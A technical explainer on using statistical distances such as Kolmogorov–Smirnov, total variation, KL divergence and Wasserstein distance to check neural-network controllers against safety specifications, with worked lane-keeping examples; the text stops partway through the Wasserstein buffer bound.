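# Statistical distances for checking neural-network controllers against safety specifications

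## The control loop, the safety specification and what is being compared

A neural-network controller is a neural network that chooses a machine's commands, such as the steering angle of a car, the thrust of a drone or the joint positions of a walking robot. Engineers train these networks on examples or by trial and error in a simulator, but training does not prove how the machine will behave. They therefore check the trained controller against a safety specification, a precise statement of what must never happen, or must always hold, during a run.

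One common statistical check compares the machine's recorded behaviour under the network with a reference, such as the same machine under an older, trusted controller or a simulation of the machine. Behaviour varies from run to run, so the engineer compares two probability distributions and uses a statistical distance to express their difference as one number. The best known is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution functions. The safety implications of a small distance depend on which quantity the engineer compared and what the specification requires of that quantity.

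### The closed loop

When a neural network steers a car, each command moves the car and changes what the network sees next. The controller and the machine, each reacting to the other, form a closed loop. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a survey of 104 papers on control and verification, describes this loop as a cycle of sensing, decision, actuation and environment. A small steering error can die out or grow over the next few cycles, so testing the network on isolated inputs is not enough to determine how the car will drive.

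Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, write the loop as two equations, one for the motion and one for the sensors:

X(t+1) = f(X(t), u(Y(t)), V(t)), starting from X(0) = X₀

Y(t) = g(X(t), W(t))

X(t) is the state at step t, a list of numbers such as position, heading and speed. Y(t) is the sensor reading, and u is the neural network that turns that reading into a command. The function f describes the dynamics, the physical law that takes the machine from one state to the next. V(t) is a disturbance such as a gust or a patch of ice, and W(t) is measurement noise. One test case is a small racing car that drives down a hallway with 90-degree turns and senses the walls with a laser scanner.

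The noise W and the disturbance V enter the control loop at different places. In *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the network chooses its action from a state distorted by sensor noise, but the machine's next state depends on its true current state. A bad reading therefore makes the network steer as if the car were somewhere else, without directly changing the car's position.

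A trajectory is the sequence of states X(0), X(1), X(2) and so on in one run. The network always computes the same command from the same reading, so runs differ only because of the random initial state X₀, the disturbances and the noise. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) adds uncertain parameters, such as an unknown mass, to these sources of variation. It also separates inputs whose distribution the engineer knows from inputs that somebody could manipulate, as in a rare malicious attack. A probability computed from sampled runs applies only to the first kind, because an attacker does not draw inputs from the engineer's distribution.

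### The specification as a set to avoid

The simplest safety specification is a set of unsafe states, such as every position outside the lane, that the trajectory must not enter. Zhi and colleagues call a system almost-surely safe if, from every allowed initial state, the trajectory stays out of the unsafe set forever with probability 1. Where noise makes this impossible, they ask instead for a lower and an upper bound on the probability of staying out.

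Such a probability depends on the length of the run. Suppose a car leaves its lane with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step, whatever happened before. It stays in its lane for 1,000 steps in about 90% of runs, but it is certain to leave eventually. For systems like this, Zhi and colleagues bound the probability over a finite number of steps, because the bound for unlimited time is zero and therefore uninformative.

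Their definitions also apply to each allowed start separately, whereas a sample of runs averages over starts. If one start in a thousand always leads to a crash, about 0.1% of the sampled runs crash for that reason, even though the claim that the car is safe from every start is false. Methods that compute reachable sets, meaning all states the closed loop can be in at a given time, address that claim.

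### Signal temporal logic and the safety margin

Many rules involve deadlines or an order of events, which a set of forbidden states expresses badly. Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced, is a formal language for them. In the version that Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, set out, the building block is a function μ that turns a state into a number, together with the condition μ ≥ 0. For lane keeping, μ can be the distance d from the car to the nearest lane edge, counted as negative once the car is outside. Two operators then place the condition in time:

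- "Always", written G with a time interval, requires the condition at every moment of the interval. The lane rule for a four-second run is G[0,4] (d ≥ 0).
- "Eventually", written F with a time interval, requires the condition at some moment of the interval. It expresses goals, such as reaching a charging station within a minute.

Formulas can be nested. For example, a rule in *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2020) requires a quantity whose magnitude exceeds 0.5 to fall below 0.5 within 0.6 time units and stay there for 1.5 time units.

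A yes-or-no verdict on such a rule does not show how close a run came to breaking it. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) gives an example with two signals and the rule that a value falling below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Both signals obey the rule, but one barely does, and a little added noise makes it fail. The safety margin, called robustness in the literature, is a single number that measures how close the run came. It is positive if the specification held, and larger the further the run was from breaking it. A negative margin measures how badly the run broke the rule.

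The margin follows from the formula by a few replacements. A basic condition contributes the value of μ. "Always" becomes a minimum over time, "eventually" a maximum over time, "and" the smaller of two margins, and "not" a change of sign. Take a car whose distance to the lane edge, read once a second, runs as follows:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d to the lane edge (m) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
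| d − 0.6 (m) | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The margin for "always inside the lane" is the smallest entry in the row for d, which is 0.2 metres at second 2. If that entry had been −0.1, the margin would have been −0.1 however well the car drove in the other four seconds. A second requirement might be that the car is at least 0.6 metres from the edge at second 3 or second 4. Its margin is the larger of −0.2 and 0.1, which is 0.1. The margin for both requirements together is the smaller of 0.2 and 0.1, which is also 0.1.

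Fainekos and Pappas proved that when the basic conditions measure distance to the boundary of the permitted set, a signal satisfies the specification if its distance from a recorded signal that satisfies it is always less than the recorded signal's margin. For example, if a car keeps its lane with a margin of 0.2 metres, a second car that always stays less than 0.2 metres from the first car's path also keeps its lane. The margin is a lower bound on the deviation a run can tolerate.

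The margin carries the units of the conditions, so if a formula combines metres with degrees, the minimum depends on how the engineer scaled them. A computer also checks the signal only at sampled moments, and a car can cross the line and return between them. Fainekos and Pappas extend the sampled verdict to continuous time if, among other conditions, the signal cannot move further between samples than the margin allows. The car in the table has a margin of 0.2 metres but moves 0.3 metres between some readings, so one reading a second is too few for their argument to apply.

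### The distribution function

Since the start, the disturbances and the noise are random, the margin is itself a random variable, as Cleaveland and colleagues point out: each run yields one value, and repeated runs yield a spread of values. A distribution function describes the spread. For a random quantity M it gives, for each value x, the probability that M is at most x:

F(x) = P(M ≤ x)

The function rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. When M is the safety margin, the function's value just below x = 0 is the probability that a run breaks the specification, and its values from x = 0 upward show how large the safe runs' margins were.

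An engineer with recorded runs uses the empirical version, which replaces probabilities with sample fractions. Five runs with margins 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 give an empirical value of 0.6 at x = 0.3, because three of the five margins are at most 0.3. The value at x = 0 is 0, which is weak evidence of safety, because a controller that fails in one run out of ten would still complete five runs without a failure more than half the time.

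### Three meanings of "the distribution of states"

Papers that compare the behaviour of two systems often speak of a distribution of states, and the phrase can refer to three different objects.

A comparison of **states at one time** uses only where the cars are at a chosen moment, such as second 2, in every run. It leaves out where each car was before and where it went next. A common variant pools the states from all moments. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, do this for a four-legged robot and its simulator. They collect joint positions, joint velocities and commands, drop the time order, and compare the simulated values with the real ones joint by joint. They acknowledge that this removes all temporal information, and they include velocities to restore some of it. The method suits their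 purpose, which is to tune the simulator, because it needs neither motion capture nor synchronised starts. But it doesn't compare the robot's position in the room, so a robot that walks normally towards a stairwell produces much the same joint data as one that walks normally away from it.

Some comparisons reduce each trajectory to one number, such as its safety margin. Wang and colleagues use the settling time, which is the time a car needs to steady itself in its lane. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) describes 150,000 random closed-loop experiments, each reduced to an indicator that is zero or less only if the state constraints held throughout. Comparing such numbers can be directly relevant to the specification, provided the number was chosen with it in mind.

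**Whole trajectories.** Each draw from the distribution is a complete run. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) models a simulator as one distribution over trajectories and the deployed system as another. A distribution over complete runs determines the distribution of every snapshot and every margin. But a run of 100 steps with four state variables is a point in 400 dimensions, and estimating distances between distributions in so many dimensions takes a lot of data. Dao and Fern give this as one reason for comparing one joint at a time.

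Snapshots do not determine margins, even if there is one for every moment. Suppose that at each of ten moments 1% of cars are outside the lane. If the same cars are outside every time, 1% of runs break the rule. If a different 1% are outside each time, 10% of runs break it. The ten snapshots can be identical in both cases, so no distance between snapshots can distinguish the two controllers.

Some robot evaluations measure the levels separately for this or a similar reason. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) uses one measure for the difference in success rates between simulation and reality and another for the divergence between simulated and real trajectories. *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026) reports the number of goals reached per trial separately from measures taken at each time step.

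### Where the reference comes from

The reference distribution is the one with which the engineer compares the observed behaviour, and its origin limits what a close match can show.

A trusted controller is the most direct choice for comparison. Wang and colleagues consider lane keeping by model predictive control, a method that repeatedly predicts the car's motion and solves an optimisation problem for the best steering. It is precise but requires a lot of computation, so engineers would like to replace it with a neural network. Comparing the settling times of the two closed loops shows whether the replacement leaves that property nearly unchanged. A faithful copy also reproduces the old controller's faults, so if the original leaves the lane in 2% of runs, the copy does too.

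Comparison with a model or simulator has a different aim. Engineers test a design at length in simulation and want the results to hold for the real machine, or for a revised design, without repeating every test. Conformance means closeness of two systems in a stated sense, intended to let results for one carry over to the other. Qin and colleagues study which senses of closeness achieve this. Engineers must also show that the simulated system meets the specification. Li and colleagues state more generally that a guarantee proved for a model holds for the deployed machine if the assumptions connecting the two hold. One of their examples is the assumption of no distribution shift, which means that the data in use follow the same distribution as the training and calibration data. A statistical distance can test that assumption.

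Comparing a network's inputs with its training data gives the weakest evidence of safety. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (Tonguz and Taschin, 2025) studies a neural network that controls traffic lights, and compares how vehicles are distributed among the eight signal phases of a junction in training and in later use. This distribution is an input to the control loop, so it describes the conditions the network faces but not how the network handles them. A close match shows that the conditions resemble those in training, which is reassuring only if the network performed well there.

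### A lane-keeping car

We can work through these distinctions with an invented example in which a car must stay in its lane. The margin of a run is the car's smallest distance to the lane edge, and it is negative if the car left the lane. Lane keeping is a common setting in research. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) uses two neural lane-keeping controllers on a long left turn in the driving simulator CARLA. In an earlier analysis of the same controllers, some trajectories violated the specification.

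Under the trusted controller, the margin is uniform between 0 and 1 metre: every value in that range is equally likely, and the car never leaves the lane. Under the neural controller, 99% of runs follow exactly the same distribution, and the remaining 1% end 0.5 metres outside the lane, with a margin of −0.5. Write F for the distribution function of the margin under the trusted controller and G for the one under the neural controller:

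| Margin x (m) | F(x), trusted controller | G(x), neural controller |
|---|---|---|
| below −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| from −0.5 to just below 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| from 0 to 1 | x | 0.01 + 0.99x |
| above 1 | 1 | 1 |

Just below zero, F is 0 and G is 0.01, so the trusted controller meets the specification in every run and the neural controller breaks it in about one run in a hundred.

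## How the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is computed and what a test on it shows

The KS distance between the two lane-keeping controllers can be computed from the last table. From −0.5 metres to just below 0, the two distribution functions differ by 0.01. From 0 to 1 metre, the difference at x metres is 0.01 × (1 − x), which shrinks from 0.01 to 0. Everywhere else the functions agree. The KS distance is the largest of these differences, 0.01. In practice, an engineer doesn't have the two functions and has to estimate the distance from recorded runs.

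### From recorded runs to a distance

Suppose the engineer knows the reference distribution function F exactly and has m runs under the neural controller, with empirical distribution function Gₘ. The one-sample KS distance is

D = max over x of |Gₘ(x) − F(x)|

If the reference is itself a set of n recorded runs, their empirical function Fₙ takes the place of F. This gives the two-sample distance:

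D = max over x of |Fₙ(x) − Gₘ(x)|

In an example with five runs under the neural controller, the margins are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 metres, and the trusted controller's exact distribution function is F(x) = x. At 0.3 the empirical function jumps from 0.2 to 0.6, while F is 0.3, so the gap is 0.1 just before the jump and 0.3 at it. No other jump produces a larger gap, so D = 0.3. The gap only needs to be checked just before and at each jump, because the empirical function is flat between jumps.

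For the two-sample distance, let five runs under the trusted controller have margins 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The engineer sorts all ten values and computes both sample fractions at each:

| Margin x (m) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted controller | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Neural controller | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
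| Gap | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The distance is 0.4, reached at x = 0.3. It depends only on the order of the ten values, so measuring the margins in feet, or on a logarithmic scale if they are all positive, would not change it. For the same reason, one set of critical values works for every continuous distribution.

### The test of equality

Two samples from the same distribution almost never have identical empirical distribution functions, so a positive distance D does not by itself show that the underlying distributions differ. The null hypothesis of the KS test is that both samples come from the same distribution. At the 5% level, the engineer rejects this hypothesis if D exceeds a critical value that it would exceed at most 5% of the time if the hypothesis were true.

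*Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case* (Wei and Dudley, 2011) gives an exact formula, taken from Gnedenko and Korolyuk, for small samples of equal size. For two sets of five runs from the same distribution, D is at least 0.4 about 87% of the time. With five runs on each side, the engineer can reject equality at the 5% level only if D = 1, meaning every margin in one sample lies below every margin in the other.

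For large samples of sizes n and m, the engineer rejects equality at the 5% level if

D > 1.358 × √((n + m)/(nm))

The constant comes from the approximation that the chance of √(nm/(n + m)) × D exceeding z is 2·exp(−2z²). Setting this chance to 0.05 gives z = 1.358. For two samples of equal size, Wei and Dudley proved that 2·exp(−2z²) is an upper bound on the chance at every z if and only if each sample has at least 458 members. For smaller samples, the factor must be slightly larger than 2, and 2.17 is enough if each sample has at least four members.

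With 1,000 runs under each lane-keeping controller, the critical value is 1.358 × √(2/1,000), or about 0.061. The true distance is 0.01, about a sixth of that. Replacing the runs that left the lane, about ten in all, with runs from the trusted controller's distribution would give two samples from the same distribution and change D by no more than about 0.01. The test can therefore reject on the original data only if two samples from one distribution differ by at least about 0.051, which happens in fewer than one experiment in six. In the rest, the engineer finds no significant difference between a controller that never leaves the lane and one that leaves it in 1% of runs.

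The same 2,000 runs contain strong evidence of the fault. If the two controllers were equally likely to fail, all ten failures would come from the same controller only about once in 500 experiments. The KS test uses this evidence inefficiently because it applies the same threshold along the whole range of margins. Its critical value falls to 0.01 only at about 36,900 runs per controller.

### How many runs fix a distribution function

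The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far an empirical distribution function strays from the true one. If the n runs are independent and all follow the distribution function F, then for every ε > 0

P(max over x of |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved it in 1956 with an unspecified constant in front, and Massart showed in 1990 that the constant can be 2. The bound holds for every sample size and every F, so the engineer can solve it for n. To be wrong with probability at most δ, it is enough that

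n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.689. To know the distribution function to within 0.01 everywhere, the engineer needs 3.689/(2 × 0.0001), or about 18,400 runs. Knowing it to within 0.001 takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.84 million.

| Runs (on each side, for the test) | DKW accuracy, 95% confidence | Two-sample critical value, 5% level |
|---|---|---|
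| 100 | ±0.136 | 0.192 |
| 1,000 | ±0.043 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | ±0.014 | 0.019 |
| 18,445 | ±0.010 | 0.014 |
| 1,844,440 | ±0.001 | 0.0014 |

These numbers do not depend on how complicated the machine is. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, use the inequality to analyse simulated runs of formal models, one of which has 17 billion states. They draw a band of width ε above and below the empirical function. The whole true function lies inside this band with the chosen confidence, so they can read several quantities off the band at once without a separate allowance for error in each. One is a quantile, such as the margin that 95% of runs exceed.

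The band is less useful for rare failures. After 1,000 runs without a failure, it only gives an upper bound of 4.3% on the probability of failure. It also gives no useful lower limit for the margin that 99% of runs exceed, because the band's uncertainty is larger than the remaining 1%. *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025) compares the DKW band with one that is much narrower at both ends of the distribution, where its width shrinks roughly like (log log n)/n instead of 1/√n. An engineer who only wants the probability of a negative margin can bound it without a band, using far fewer runs.

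### Equality and closeness

If the KS test does not reject equality, the data are compatible with equality, but they may be equally compatible with a large difference. With three runs on each side, the test can never reject at the 5% level, so every pair of controllers would pass if non-rejection counted as success. Under that rule, collecting less data makes it easier for controllers that differ to pass.

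Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give such a rule for medical AI: reject equality if the statistic exceeds its critical value, and otherwise "accept" it. This is reasonable for an alarm, where monitoring continues unless the test rejects, but failing to reject is not evidence that nothing has changed. They also propose a test with a tolerance, in which the null hypothesis is that performance has dropped by no more than a chosen amount. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the drop exceeds that amount, but failing to reject it does not show that the drop is within that amount.

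To show that the distance is small, the engineer has to assume, instead of equality, that the true distance is at least some tolerance c, and reject that assumption only if the observed distance is far enough below c. Wang and colleagues built a test that decides whether the distance is below or above c, with a confidence level for either answer, and used it on lane-keeping networks. They note that the ordinary KS test controls the error only for rejecting equality.

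*One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (Underwood and Paillusson, 2024) extends the DKW inequality to samples from two different distributions. The result determines how far below c the observed distance must be. If the reference distribution is known exactly, the observed distance is within ε of the true one with the same probability as in the original inequality, so about 18,400 runs again give an accuracy of 0.01. If both distributions are known only from samples, the paper's bound gives an accuracy of about 0.072 at 95% confidence with 1,000 runs from each, and an accuracy of 0.01 requires about 52,000 runs from each.

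Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and the engineer has 1,000 runs of each controller. The observed distance must be below 0.028 for the test to pass. Two samples of this size from the same distribution differ by more than 0.037 half the time, so even an exact copy of the trusted controller would pass only about one time in six. A tolerance of 0.1 is also loose for a safety margin, because it allows a controller that fails in nearly 10% of runs.

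With large samples, by contrast, the test can reject equality even when the new controller is slightly safer. For two million runs of each controller, the critical value is about 0.0014. If the new controller keeps every margin two millimetres larger than the old one, the KS distance in the lane example is 0.002, so the test will usually reject equality.

### One run, one observation

Both the test and the DKW inequality require independent observations from one distribution. Successive states of a single run are not independent, because a car that is 20 centimetres from the lane edge now will be in nearly the same place a tenth of a second later. A log of 1,000 states from one run may contain little more information than a few of those states.

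The calculation can go badly wrong if readings from the same run are treated as independent. In an extreme case, a car settles at a constant distance from the lane edge, and that distance differs from run to run with the load the car carries. An engineer records ten runs with 1,000 readings each. If all 10,000 readings were independent, the engineer could estimate the distribution function to within 0.014. But each run supplies only one independent observation, so the accuracy is 0.43. If the engineer then compares the controller with itself on ten new runs, the distance is at least 0.1, because each empirical function rises in steps of 0.1. The critical value for 10,000 readings a side is 0.019, so the test rejects equality every time, even though the controller has not changed.

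The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as its safety margin, and draw the starting state and disturbances independently for each run. The sample size is then the number of runs.

### Checking while the runs come in

Engineers often look at the results after every batch and stop once they are satisfied. This invalidates the guarantee even if the runs are independent, because a 95% statement has a 5% chance of error at one sample size fixed in advance, and every additional look is another opportunity for error. If two controllers are identical and the engineer repeats the 5% test indefinitely as batches accumulate, it will eventually reject equality with probability 1.

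This problem affects the final calculation even if the engineer reports only that one. As Budde and colleagues explain, the decision to stop depends on the data, so the final sample can't be treated as one of fixed size. Wang and colleagues' tolerance test has this weakness. It adds runs in batches, recomputes a confidence level that is valid for a fixed sample size, and stops when that level reaches the target. The true confidence can therefore be lower than the stated one.

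Budde and colleagues divide the permitted probability of error among planned stages. With 5% in total, the first stage may use 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and each later stage half as much as the one before. The number of runs grows with the square of the stage number, for example 1,000, then 4,000, then 9,000. This more than compensates for the stricter error levels, so the accuracy improves from about 0.047 to 0.025 and then 0.018.

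A time-uniform band allows a look after every single run. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, extended the DKW inequality so that, with 95% probability, the true function stays inside the band at all sample sizes t at once. The band extends

0.85 × √((ln ln(e·t) + 8.12)/t)

above and below the empirical function, where e is the base of the natural logarithm. After 1,000 runs this is 0.086, twice the DKW value. An accuracy of 0.01 takes about 77,000 runs instead of 18,400. In return, the engineer may stop for any reason, including a promising interim result, or continue past the planned end.

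This band still assumes independent runs from an unchanging distribution. *Time-uniform confidence bands for the CDF under nonstationarity* (2023) drops that assumption. Each observation has its own distribution, which may depend on everything before it, and the band covers the average of these distributions up to the present. In *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) construct a band for the same average whose width adapts to the data. The width at a value v depends on how often a new observation has landed between the recorded values on either side of v. This happens rarely for independent data from a continuous distribution, and the band then narrows at a rate of √(ln t/t), only a little more slowly than the DKW band.

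If every new observation lands in that gap, the band at v never becomes informative. Hultberg and colleagues explain that no method can avoid this entirely, because under arbitrary dependence the empirical function may stay away from the average at some value however much data arrives. Even where the band is narrow, it describes only the average of past conditions, and a car that enters a snowstorm tomorrow may have a quite different distribution of margins.

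### Several dimensions and unordered categories

With one variable, it makes no difference whether the engineer counts the runs below x or above it, because the two fractions add up to 1 and the gap is the same. With two variables the direction matters. Suppose the engineer records whether a car is slow or fast and whether it is in the centre of the lane or near the edge:

| Share of runs | Slow, centre | Fast, centre | Slow, edge | Fast, edge |
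|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted controller | 25% | 35% | 35% | 5% |
| Neural controller | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The joint distribution function counts runs at or below a given speed and distance from the centre. The largest gap it shows is 0.1, for example where 60% of one set of runs and 50% of the other are in the centre. Counting from the fast and outer end instead gives a gap of 0.2 for cars that are both fast and near the edge, the dangerous combination. Wang and colleagues therefore compute the gap for every choice of directions and take the largest. Each added variable doubles the number of choices. The critical value can also depend on how the variables are related, so a safer way to find it is to pool the runs, split them randomly into two groups many times, and record the distance each time.

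Testing each variable separately is easier but misses changes that affect only combinations of variables. It also produces more false alarms, because twelve independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false rejection 46% of the time.

Other tests often have more power on such data, meaning they are more likely to detect a difference that exists. *Power Studies For Two-sample Methods For Multivariate Data* (2025) found that the Aslan–Zech test, which uses the distances between pairs of points, was the best or nearly the best in almost three out of four case studies with continuous data. The runner-up, a chi-square test that counts points in boxes, was close to the best in about four out of ten. Dolin and colleagues warn that with many variables, any of these tests may have low power and the required sample size grows.

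The KS test also needs values that can be put in order, as StatsRef's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* page notes, but the phases of a traffic light, which Tonguz and Taschin compare, may have no natural order. Suppose four phases each carried 25% of the vehicles in training and now carry 35%, 15%, 35% and 15%. The KS distance is 0.1 in that order, but it is 0.2 if the engineer lists the two busy phases first, even though the traffic is the same. A chi-square test gives the same result in any order because it compares the categories one by one.

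### Relatives that weight the gap differently

Other statistics use the same two distribution functions but summarise the gap between them differently. They matter for safety because failures usually lie in the lower tail of the margin, where the KS test is weak. The random error of an empirical distribution function is largest near the median. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is 0.016 where F = 0.5 and 0.003 where F = 0.01. A gap of 0.01 is therefore unremarkable near the median but noteworthy in the tail, yet the KS distance gives it the same weight in both places.

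Kuiper's statistic adds the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions in one direction to the largest gap in the other. It is as sensitive in the tails as at the median, and it suits angles such as a drone's heading because the result does not depend on where zero is placed on the circle. In the lane example, the neural controller's function is never below the trusted controller's, so one of the two gaps is zero and the Kuiper distance between the underlying distributions is again 0.01.

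The Cramér–von Mises statistic squares the gap and averages it over the whole distribution, so a small gap over a wide range can count for more than a large gap over a narrow range. The Anderson–Darling statistic also averages the squared gap, but first divides it by F(1 − F), which is proportional to the variance of the sample fraction. This gives the tails much more weight. Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling test over the KS test when shifts in rare events are critical.

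For the two lane-keeping controllers, with 1,000 runs each, the fault adds an average of about 0.017 to the Cramér–von Mises statistic, or about 4% of its critical value of 0.46 at the 5% level. It adds about 0.24 to the Anderson–Darling statistic, or about 10% of its critical value of 2.49. Both tests will therefore usually miss the fault. However, if the engineer knows the trusted controller's distribution exactly, the one-sample Anderson–Darling test can detect the fault from a single run outside the lane. That distribution gives negative margins zero probability, so one such run makes the statistic infinite.

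## Other distances, and the safety statement each one supports

The statistics so far compare distribution functions, so they work best with one ordered number per run. Other distances also apply to whole trajectories, and some depend on how far apart two outcomes are. To serve as safety evidence, a distance must bound the probability that the new controller violates the specification. Let P be the reference distribution and Q the distribution under the new controller, with violation probabilities p and q. In the lane example, p is 0 and q is 0.01.

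*On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) analyses a construction that several of these distances share. Each distance is the largest difference between a test function's average under P and its average under Q, taken over a chosen class of test functions. For the KS distance, the test functions equal 1 up to some threshold and 0 above it. Total variation uses the indicator of every event, a function that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Wasserstein distance uses functions with a slope of at most 1, and maximum mean discrepancy uses a class of smooth functions. A violation probability is the average of the indicator of the unsafe set, so a distance bounds q directly only if its class contains that indicator.

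### Total variation

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

A violation is an event, so q ≤ p + TV(P, Q). This bound holds for every specification, including one that the engineer writes after measuring the distance.

For outcomes that can be listed, total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Gibbs and Su (2002) note in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* that some authors omit the factor of one half, as Sriperumbudur and colleagues do. A published value of 0.02 may therefore be 0.01 under the definition used here.

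Gibbs and Su also give an equivalent definition, in which total variation is the smallest share of pairs that differ across all ways of pairing runs under P with runs under Q. In the lane example, every run of the neural controller has an identical partner except the 1% that leave the lane, so the total variation between the margins is 0.01 and the bound q ≤ 0.01 is exact.

The KS distance gives the same bound here because "the margin is below zero" is a threshold event. Every threshold on the margin is an event about the margin, and every event about the margin is an event about the trajectory, namely that the run is one of those with such a margin. Each step enlarges the set of events over which the maximum runs, so

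KS(margins) ≤ TV(margins) ≤ TV(trajectories)

The KS distance between margins is therefore enough for the one specification that defines the margin, but it is less informative about other events. If a heading must stay between −5 and 5 degrees, the violation probabilities can differ by up to twice the KS distance between the headings, because the rule has two thresholds. This factor grows with the number of separate forbidden ranges, such as engine speeds that cause resonance.

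Total variation covers all such events, but it can be large for reasons unrelated to safety. If someone rounds the trusted controller's margins down to whole centimetres, the KS distance between the rounded and original values is 0.01, but the total variation is 1 because the set of whole centimetres has probability 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other. The same happens with trajectories in a noise-free closed loop, where the starting state determines the whole run. If two controllers' commands move the car even slightly differently from almost every start, they have no trajectories in common and the total variation is 1, even if both cars always keep their lane.

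### Kullback–Leibler divergence and the f-divergences

An f-divergence compares the two probabilities of each outcome by their ratio:

D(Q‖P) = sum over outcomes x of P(x) · f(Q(x)/P(x))

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so two identical distributions have divergence 0. For continuous quantities, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. Setting f(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives total variation, and f(t) = t·ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) when x follows Q. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that total variation is the only non-trivial f-divergence that is also a largest difference over a class of test functions. Bounding q with any other f-divergence requires an additional inequality.

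The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. In the lane example, KL(Q‖P) is infinite because the neural controller sometimes produces a margin of −0.5, which the trusted controller never does. In the other direction, P's density is 1/0.99 times Q's at every margin the trusted controller can produce, so KL(P‖Q) = ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01005.

The usual route from the KL divergence to probabilities is Pinsker's inequality:

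TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL/2)

It holds for either order. Here it gives q ≤ 0.071, seven times the true value. A sharper bound follows from the data-processing inequality, by which summarising the data never increases an f-divergence. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, use it to transfer a bound from an agent's internal summary of past observations to the actual state. An engineer can summarise each run by whether it broke the specification, which leaves two outcomes:

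p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(P‖Q)

With p = 0, this reduces to −ln(1 − q) ≤ 0.01005, and hence q ≤ 0.01, which is exact.

KL(Q‖P), the order that is infinite in the lane example, is the more informative one when it is finite. A failure with probability zero under the reference then also has probability zero under the new controller. The bound on rare failures is also tight. If the reference fails in one run in 10,000 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.01, the two-outcome inequality, with P and Q exchanged, limits the new controller's failure probability to about 0.4%, while Pinsker's inequality limits it only to 7.1%. Some versions of conformal prediction, which turns past scores into a bound on a new one, also use an f-divergence to limit the distribution shift they allow for.

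### Wasserstein distance and the buffer

Neither total variation nor the KL divergence depends on how far apart two outcomes are. If the runs that leave the lane ended 5 metres outside it instead of 0.5, neither value would change. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other:

W(P, Q) = min over pairings of the average of |X − Y|, where X follows P and Y follows Q

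Moving the 1% of runs at −0.5 metres and spreading them evenly between 0 and 1 metre turns the neural controller's margins into the trusted controller's. Those runs move 1 metre on average, so the distance is 0.01 × 1 metre = 0.01 metres. If they had ended 5 metres outside the lane, the distance would be 0.01 × 5.5 metres = 0.055 metres.

The indicator of the unsafe set jumps from 1 to 0 at the boundary, so it isn't among the functions with a slope of at most 1. A bound on q therefore needs a buffer of some width η around the unsafe set. Take the best pairing of X and Y. If Y is unsafe, then either X is within η of the unsafe set, or X and Y are at least η apart. By Markov's inequality, the probability of the second case is at most the average distance divided by η. Therefore

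q ≤ P(X comes within η of the unsafe set) + W/η

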